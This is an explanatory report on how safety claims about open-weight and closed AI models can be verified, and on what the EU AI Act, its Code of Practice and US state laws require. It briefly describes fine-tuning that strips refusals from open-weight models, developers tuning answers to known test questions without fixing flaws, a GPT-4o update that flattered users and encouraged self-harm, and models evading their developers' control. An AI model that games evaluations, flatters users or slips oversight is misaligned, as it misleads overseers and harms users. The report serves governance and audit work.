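# Documenting and Verifying Safety Practices at Open-Weight and Closed AI Developers

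## Model releases, safety documents and what it means to verify them

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products, from chatbots to coding tools. Developers of the most capable models publish safety documents that describe what a model can do, how they tested it and what they did to limit misuse. Verifying such a document means checking its claims against the underlying evidence, such as the model itself, training records, test logs or internal company papers. How much an outsider can verify depends heavily on whether the developer lets other people download the model or keeps it on its own computers and sells access to it.

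### Weights and the range of releases

The main thing a developer releases or withholds is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Together with the code to run them, they make up a working model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that loading them at their original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of graphics memory, which requires eleven NVIDIA H100 chips costing roughly $300,000 in total. A home computer can't run the model this way, but people can rent the hardware. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without anything more from Meta.

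*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access to AI systems, from most closed to most open. Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system, such as DeepMind's early language model Gopher. In a staged release, the developer widens access over time, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, ending with the largest. Hosted access lets people use the model through a website or app, and API access lets other people's software send inputs to the model and receive outputs. The fifth level is downloadable weights, and the sixth is a fully open release, with every component public.

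A developer can combine any of the other arrangements with staging, which determines when people get access, or gating, which determines who gets it. In 2026 Anthropic gated a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks unaided, by offering it only to trusted defenders under a programme called Project Glasswing (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Gating works tolerably well for a closed model because the developer can close an account, but much less well for downloads, because an approved user can send the file to somebody else. Staging can fail in a similar way. Solaiman records that Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and meant to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked twelve days into the hosted stage.

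A more recent staged release went roughly to plan. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security holes than intended. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the weights appeared on 28 August, after the announced date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff helped to write, says that vetted security partners first tried the model in controlled settings and that API access came before the download. The licence requires a security review only for organisations with annual turnover above $10 billion, before they offer the model to others as a service, according to the Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (IT之家, 2026).

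People often call all downloadable models "open source", which causes confusion. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that the label covers both models with public weights and models with everything public. In ordinary software, open source means that anyone can read, change and share the code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object in *Beyond the Binary* that the label overstates how much AI developers have disclosed, because most "open" releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. European Union law attaches its own conditions to the term. It is more exact to call a model open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not its data and training code are public, and fully open if its weights, training data and training code are all public. A closed model's weights stay with the developer or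 its hosts, and others use the model through a service.

Under this classification, OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are closed. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V4 among the models released with weights but without data or training code. It lists OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 among the fully open models. It also counts NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as fully open, even though NVIDIA left out some training data that it had no right to redistribute.

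### Why nobody can undo a weight release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI has also published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have made it harder to find by taking down the official copy, but the copies already on other people's machines would have kept working.

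The developer also can't reliably repair those copies. Software makers push security fixes to their users, who install them because the flaw endangers their own machines. Zingg and colleagues observe that downloaded models have no comparable channel for fixes, that a fix may not fit a copy whose owner has altered it, and that someone who wants the flaw, for example to help make a weapon, has no reason to install the fix. Filters that sit outside the model and block dangerous questions or answers don't help much either, because whoever runs the weights can leave them off. A licence can forbid a use but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban. Tse and colleagues call weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them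 back.

This permanence helps verification, a benefit often missed in arguments about misuse. A downloaded model stays the same unless its owner changes it, and Solaiman and colleagues list this guarantee among the benefits of running a model locally. By contrast, OpenAI's control over its hosted model let it both introduce a bad update in 2025 and withdraw it.

### The safety documents

The oldest of the documents is the model card, which researchers led by Margaret Mitchell proposed in 2019. The developer writes it to describe one model to the people who will use it, build on it or study it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers now commonly use model cards to publish the results of pre-release tests, along with basic facts about the model's training and limitations. A system card covers a model together with what surrounds it, such as filters and tools. Developers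 use the two names loosely, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and many "model cards" discuss the whole system. The difference still matters to anyone checking a claim, because a filter is part of the system, and someone who downloads only the weights does not get the filter's refusals.

The card for an open-weight model is usually published alongside the files on a hosting platform, a site that distributes weights or runs models made by others. The *GLM-5.3* page on the platform Hugging Face, for instance, has a card, a licence, the files and code for loading the model. Z.ai reported in the card that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit security holes, up from its predecessor's 24.4. Cornelißen found the card unusually frank on this subject but noted that all the figures came from the developer. Model cards vary considerably in how much they disclose.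 *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 of them and found that more than 90 per cent included technical categories of information, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

The usual model card leaves out information needed by people who build on an open-weight model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate "safety card" on which the developer records which earlier model this one came from, what safety training it had, and whether people or another AI system supplied the feedback for that training. European Union law adds a training-content summary, in which the developer publicly describes the data used to train the model.

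A safety framework, by contrast, sets out a company's published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks that twelve developers issued after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It notes that legislation has begun to draw on them, so their readers now include lawmakers and regulators. Anthropic (2026) calls its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary. A framework consists largely of promises about the company's conduct, and questioning a model cannot show whether the company kept them.

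The risk report falls somewhere between the two. In it, a developer sets out the risks of particular models and why it judges them acceptable. Anthropic introduced such reports in February 2026 to "quantify risk across all our deployed models". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as going beyond system cards by giving an overall assessment. The public version may be redacted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets rules for redactions, for choosing external reviewers and for deciding what those reviewers may see.

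### Kinds of access

Verification usually depends most on what a reviewer is allowed to see. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) supply the standard terms for levels of access. With black-box access, a reviewer can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. With white-box access, the reviewer can inspect the model's weights and its internal states as it runs, and can also modify the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Grey-box access lies in between and gives some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. "Outside-the-box" access covers the developer's training data, source code, internal documents and findings from its own tests.

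Access to company records is separate from access to the model, not a level above it. In the scheme of Casper, Kolt and colleagues, a checker needs the records to assess the developer's methods and data, and needs the model to run tests. Publishing weights gives everyone white-box access but does not give them the records, so an open-weight developer can be as secretive as a closed one about how it tested its model. A closed developer can let auditors run any analysis they like on a model without letting them copy it, which the same paper calls "de facto white-box" access.

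Researchers disagree about how much black-box access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Earlier that year, Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that there are far too many possible inputs to test, that the tester's choice of questions influences the results, and that a developer who knows the questions can change the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. These positions are compatible, since black-box testing can find faults even if it can't rule them out.

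A checker with black-box access can disprove a claim that a model is safe by finding one dangerous answer, but even a thousand refusals would not prove the claim.

### One claim, three questions

A reader who wants to rely on a model card's claim that "the model refuses requests for help with dangerous biology" needs to find out three things.

A developer's claim that its model refuses certain requests rests on a test. Someone wrote a set of requests, put them to a particular version of the model and decided which answers counted as refusals. Outsiders cannot see that test without access to company records, but they can run their own. If the model is open-weight, they can download it, try other requests in other languages as often as needed, and examine its internals for knowledge that does not appear in its answers. If it is closed, they can send requests to the service, but usually cannot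 tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Some developers bring in outsiders before release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company gave four organisations early access to its open-weight model Inkling. One of them, FAR.AI, tested it for dangerous biological and other weapons-related abilities.

The claim becomes harder to check if the developer adds a reason, for instance that the model cannot help because its training data contained no dangerous biology. Zingg and colleagues argue that even a fully open release does not currently settle this, since an outsider has no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data. Retraining a large model is too expensive, and two training runs on the same data will almost certainly produce different weights.

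People who download a model's weights can easily check part of whether they have the model the developer tested. They compute a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes, and compare it with the developer's. A match rules out a doctored copy from a lookalike website, but only the test records can show that the developer ran its biology test on that same file. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company and never hold the file. Much like users of a closed model, they have to trust that the service runs the model it advertises and that no later update has changed how it behaves. They can compare answers over time or repeat published tests, but Zingg and colleagues list few other options.

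A safety claim about a model may no longer hold after others modify the model. Others can change little about a closed model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model on the provider's machines, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which this got past safeguards, but the provider can watch for it and cut the customer off. Anyone can modify an open-weight model to produce a new one, called a derivative, and can train the refusals out. Thinking Machines accepts this about its own release and states that refusal "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" once the weights are public.

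So the company instead tested Inkling's marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests. This is a tampering test, in which the tester modifies a model to find out what it could do without its safeguards. The company found that these versions gave no new help with biological or other weapons compared with open-weight models that people could already download. This claim holds up better than the sentence about refusals, because removing the refusals does not make it false. But it depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities, and on which other models were available that month.

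Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own paperwork may therefore end up with a derivative that answers questions the original declined. The original model card remains accurate for the original model, but someone has to rerun the biology test on the derivative, and the original developer may not know the derivative exists.

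## Legal texts: what the European Union requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. One of its chapters requires developers of general-purpose AI models to write certain documents. Developers of the most capable models must also test them and reduce their risks. These duties fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it on the EU market under its own name, free or for payment. The provider can be based anywhere in the world.

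The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret these terms. Under the guidelines, a company that uploads weights to a public repository has placed the model on the market, just like a company that sells access through an API. The provider is the uploader, not the repository's owner. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

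Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training took ten times that much computation.

Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but those with models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026.

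### Who gets which document

Article 53 sets the basic duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, including the latest amendments.

The longest document is the technical documentation, which describes how the provider trained and tested the model and gives the results of its evaluations. The provider keeps it up to date and hands it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities can also obtain it. According to a question-and-answer page from the Commission, the documentation also covers the model's architecture, data, computing resources and energy consumption.

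Companies that want to build the model into their own products get a separate set of information. It must describe the model's abilities and limits well enough for them to meet their own duties under the Act. It also covers intended tasks, technical requirements, and the type and origin of the training data. The provider can protect its trade secrets when writing it.

The provider must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect when rights holders have opted out of having their work mined for data. Article 53 does not require the provider to publish that policy.

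The summary of training data is the only document that Article 53 requires providers to publish. A provider must record its test results, but it can keep them from the public. A model card's claim that "the model refuses requests for help with dangerous biology" may rest on tests in the technical documentation. The AI Office can compare the claim with those tests, but Article 53 gives outside researchers no right to do so.

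Article 54 adds that a provider outside the Union must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market.

### The open-source exemption

Open-weight developers are exempt from some of these requirements if they meet conditions on licensing, the information they publish and payment.

The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's strict reading, a developer loses the exemption if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires an extra licence for anyone with more than a certain number of users, or sells separate commercial licences for particular uses. A developer may require credit and require that derivatives be distributed under the same terms. It may also verify who is downloading the model, provided it doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin.

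The guidelines are less clear about bans on dangerous uses. One paragraph allows no restrictions on use except those about attribution and onward terms. Another allows "safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and based on objective criteria. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, with its security review for very large companies, would be hard to judge. Z.ai could defend the review as a safety term, but the Commission could reply that a threshold based on a customer's size resembles the user-count clauses it rejects.

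The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The usage information must cover at least the model's input and output types, its capabilities and limitations, and whatever people need to integrate it. The list leaves out training data and training code, so a model can qualify without being fully open.

The developer can't charge for access, use, modification or distribution. The Commission also treats some indirect arrangements as charging: requiring a support contract, offering the model only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site, and, in most cases, collecting personal data as a condition of access. The developer can still sell optional support or a premium version with extra features, as long as the model itself stays free.

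A developer that meets all these conditions doesn't have to write the technical documentation, prepare the information for companies building on the model, or appoint a representative in the Union. It must still produce the copyright policy and the training-content summary because, according to the guidelines, an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law.

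The exemption rests on a premise in the Act's preamble that publishing a model's weights, architecture and usage information already ensures a high level of transparency. Critics dispute this. Publication makes the model transparent, but it doesn't reveal the developer's test records, which the developer would otherwise have to include in its technical documentation. The AI Office can still question an exempt developer, which must cooperate, but the developer doesn't have to have kept documentation that would help it answer.

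### Models with systemic risk

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the amount at which a model normally counts as general-purpose.

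The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing budgets well ahead, this can mean notifying before training starts. The provider can argue in its notification that its model is not among the most advanced. This may get easier with time, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time. But the provider can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the duty to reduce risk, not as a reason to be exempt from it. The obligations continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

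Article 55 then requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack.

A provider of a model with systemic risk must meet all of these obligations even if it releases the model under an open licence, and it loses the open-source exemption from the documentation duties in Articles 53 and 54. The Act requires less paperwork under that exemption because the developer already publishes a good deal. But publishing weights does not show that the developer has assessed the model's risks, nor does it make a dangerous ability less dangerous. Free distribution may well increase the model's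 reach, which is part of the definition of systemic risk. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer that assesses the risks only after release has lost its best chance to act on what it finds.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model but doesn't specify when, or who should do it. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document written by independent experts, supplies much of this detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired its working groups.

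A provider that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Other providers must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's one by one, and according to the guidelines, they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signing does not prove compliance, and under the Act only official European technical standards give a provider the presumption that it complies. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

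artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) goes through the commitments. On transparency, signatories fill in a standard documentation form, keep it for at least ten years and normally give companies building on the model the information they need within 14 days. The Code encourages them to publish the form but doesn't demand it.

Safety frameworks were previously voluntary promises, but under the safety chapter a signatory must send the AI Office a complete, unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of finalising it. Before releasing a model, it must also submit a report covering the risks it found, how it reduced them and what outside evaluators did. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. Signatories have to publish summaries of these documents only where that is needed to reduce risk.

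The framework must also say who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance about it. An inspector can then check, for example, whether the company has people assigned to provide assurance and whether they have access to the information they need.

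The Code goes furthest beyond the Act's wording in requiring external evaluation. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model, with two exceptions. A signatory can skip this testing if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, based on benchmark results and features such as architecture, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The scope of the second exception depends on how hard the signatory has to look. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the evaluation field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent, so this exception could apply to many models in the early years.

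After release, signatories give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is already available for evaluation. They promise not to take legal or technical action against evaluators who test in good faith and follow rules on responsible disclosure. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days.

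The Code treats open weights differently from closed ones. Its documentation commitments do not cover free and open-source models without systemic risk, which matches the Act's exemption. It accepts public release of the weights as one way of giving evaluators the free access they are due. Signatories must guard a model against theft only until they publish its weights or retire it. This limit is sensible, since anyone can download published weights. Until publication, however, a developer planning an open release must protect its weights as carefully as a closed developer does.

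Other parts of the Code fit closed models better. Its list of safety measures includes refusal training, filters, continuous monitoring and phased access. The developer of a closed model can apply them all, but a developer that publishes weights loses control of filters and monitoring, so it has to rely on fewer measures to show that the risk is acceptable.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties. The guidelines list its powers:

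- It can request documents and information from a provider, a power it has begun to use.
- It can evaluate a model itself.
- It can ask a provider to take measures, which range from reducing a risk to recalling the model from the market.
- It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. For a company with €100 million in turnover, 3 per cent is only €3 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million.

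Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the evaluation power applies to models before their release. This matters most for open-weight models, because only then would an order to withhold the model be fully effective. A recall can end access to a closed model within the Union, but it cannot remove the copies of an open-weight model that people already have. The AI Office may also find it harder to reach a foreign developer that qualifies for the open-source exemption, because that developer never had to appoint a representative in the Union.

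The AI Office needs little help from a developer to test a model whose weights are public, but it needs access to test a closed one. Both kinds of testing require skilled staff. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Companies that build on a model can also file a reasoned complaint about its provider, and the Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model.

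### What the 2026 amendment changed

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly to postpone its rules on "high-risk" systems such as AI safety components in products. The amendment left the articles described so far almost unchanged. It did not alter the duties in Articles 53 to 55, the open-source exemption, the 10^25 threshold, or the AI Office's powers to request information, evaluate models, order measures and impose fines. The law firm Steptoe also notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

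The amendment did change some related provisions. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through a formal legal act. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The amendment also requires that the AI Office have adequate resources.

A larger change is that the AI Office now supervises most AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from another company in the same group. When it inspects such a system, it can enter the company's premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. This power plainly covers developers that run their own chatbots, whether their models are closed or open-weight. The amendment allows inspectors to use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, so they could probably also use it to check whether a developer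 meets its duties for the underlying model. If a developer only publishes weights and other companies build the chatbots, national authorities supervise most of those chatbots, and their inspections would not give them the developer's own test records.

The amended Act also affects open-weight developers whose models end up in high-risk systems. Article 25 requires a supplier and the maker of such a system to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. It exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. The amendment adds fines for breaking this requirement. These provisions start to apply in December 2027. It is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with every company that downloads its weights without its knowledge, and the amendment does not explain how.

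### A worked example

To find out which duties apply, a developer has to estimate how much computation its training took. The guidelines offer a shortcut for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The model uses about one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four more operations to work out how to correct the weights.

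The guidelines give this formula for "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token. Many large models use only a fraction of them at a time, and for these the formula needs the number of active parameters. That follows from the guidelines' more general rule, under which a developer counts the operations that training actually performs. Take a model with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

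6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the 10^25 threshold, so the Act does not presume systemic risk. If the same model had more than about 113 billion parameters in total, a developer that used the total in the formula would wrongly conclude that the model had exceeded the threshold.

The developer must also add some computation that the formula leaves out, such as later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. It can exclude safety tests and experiments that served only to inform its staff. The guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent in the estimate. In this example, the added computation would have to be twice that of the main training run for the model to reach 10^25 floating-point operations.

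For comparison, take a larger model with 100 billion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the presumption applies. The duties then look like this, assuming that the openly licensed models meet all the conditions described above:

| Duty | Smaller model, open licence | Smaller model, closed | Larger model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes | Yes |
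| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is outside the Union | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training-content summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

If another company modifies the smaller model, the Commission considers that downstream modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4.9 trillion tokens of further training. Very few companies do that much, and the Commission says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

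A modifier that does cross the threshold has to document only its changes, and its copyright policy and training-content summary need to cover only the data it added. If it releases the result under a qualifying open licence, it can use the exemption too. If it keeps the derivative closed, it is expected under the Act to add to the existing documentation, but there may be none if the original developer was exempt. The AI Office could then receive a careful account of only the last quarter of the training.

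If the modifier doesn't know how much computation the original training took and can't estimate it, it uses a third of 10^23 FLOP instead, or about 3.3 × 10^22. For this model that is about 150 billion tokens, roughly a thirty-third of the proper figure. Modifiers of exempt models could run into this more often, because the developers of those models don't have to tell them how much computation they used. If the smaller model was closed and a customer fine-tuned it through the developer's own service, the first question is which of them modified it. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor.

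For the larger model, the one-third threshold is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or training on about 10 trillion tokens. A modifier that exceeds it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission and meet all the obligations in Article 55. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. A modifier could also bring a smaller model into this class by training it further until the combined compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

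This rule does little about people who remove a model's safeguards. Training the refusals out of the larger model with 10 million tokens of examples would take 6 × 10^18 FLOP by the same formula, a millionth of the threshold. The Commission could in principle still treat someone who did this as a provider, because the underlying test refers to a significant change in systemic risk. But its question-and-answer page says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases and names the one-third figure as the test.

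The original developer is therefore mostly responsible for anticipating such changes. The guidelines justify the one-third rule partly on the grounds that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that it can foresee the effects of small ones, and removing refusals with little compute is among the most foreseeable changes to an open-weight model. A developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would find it hard to justify a risk assessment without a tampering test.

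### Designation below the threshold

The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure as a systemic-risk model if it concludes that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, and Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria.

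This power is useful partly because computation is an imperfect measure of ability. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the guidelines let it leave the larger model's training computation out of the small model's total. The small model could then be much more capable than one would expect from that total. The threshold can also be too low for its purpose. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The Commission can change it without a new law from Parliament. If the Commission raised the threshold, more models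 would fall below it, and designation would become more important.

If the Commission designated the smaller model in the example, the developer would owe the full set of duties as soon as it learned of the decision. It could request a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons. An open licence would no longer exempt it from writing technical documentation, so it would have to do so, possibly long after the people who ran the training had moved to other work. If the model were closed, the developer could respond to the new risk assessment by adding filters or limiting access. If the weights were already public, it could improve only unreleased versions and the services it ran itself.

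## Legal texts: what the United States and China require

No federal statute in the United States requires AI developers to publish safety documents, so the binding duties there come from three states. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December and a rewritten version in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of the wording is identical in all three laws.

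### Who the state laws cover

All three laws apply to a "frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, defines this as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same threshold, which is ten times the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Developers must count the operations used in their own later fine-tuning as well as in the original training run.

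The larger model in the EU worked example, at about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, falls below the American threshold, so its developer owes the full set of duties in the EU and none under these three laws. To reach the threshold with the same 100 billion active parameters, the developer would need about 167 trillion training tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 100 × 10^9) ≈ 1.67 × 10^14

Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, also falls well short of the threshold. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10^25 operations by the same formula.

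Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one whose gross revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York originally used a test based on computing but switched to revenue when it amended the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model does not seem to make a company a frontier developer. In California and New York, the definition covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power on the model. Illinois's shorter wording appears to have the same effect. The EU's rule for downstream modifiers starts at a third of the original training compute, whereas a modifier in these states would have to use the full 10^26 operations itself.

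The laws also cover a narrow set of risks. They define a "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

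One exclusion directly affects open-weight developers. It lets a developer disregard the risk from information that people can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This covers information in textbooks, but not information available only from other AI models. Thinking Machines' defence of Inkling, which compared it with other open-weight models, would therefore not satisfy the exclusion. A developer could still argue that its model does not "materially contribute" to the harm if an equally good model is easily available, but the statutes don't settle whether that argument would succeed.

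### What developers must publish, and when

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report need only include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A developer can comply by putting this information in a model card, and most model cards already contain all of it.

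A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims".

A large developer must also write, publish and comply with the framework. It has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, decides whether to release a model, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these matters. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the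 developer "handles" them, so a statement of good intentions is less likely to be enough there. The Illinois framework requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify any redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years. Normally every three months, large developers also give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public does not see these summaries.

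These laws give the public more information than Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which lets a European developer share all its test results only with the AI Office. But they do not cover training data, the subject of the one document Article 53 requires developers to publish. They also allow a developer to publish the risk summary at the moment of release. If the model is open-weight, an outsider who spots a serious gap in the summary then has no time to object before people copy the files.

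All three laws prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could not safely claim that "the model refuses requests for help with dangerous biology" if its own tests had shown otherwise. An open-weight developer might also have to disclose that anyone with the weights can train the refusals out, because a reader could otherwise take the claim to mean that the danger is under control. A court would have to decide whether omitting this makes the claim misleading.

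### Whether publishing weights counts as deployment

The transparency report is due when a developer "deploys" a model, which SB 53 defines as making a frontier model available to someone else "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". New York and Illinois use the same wording.

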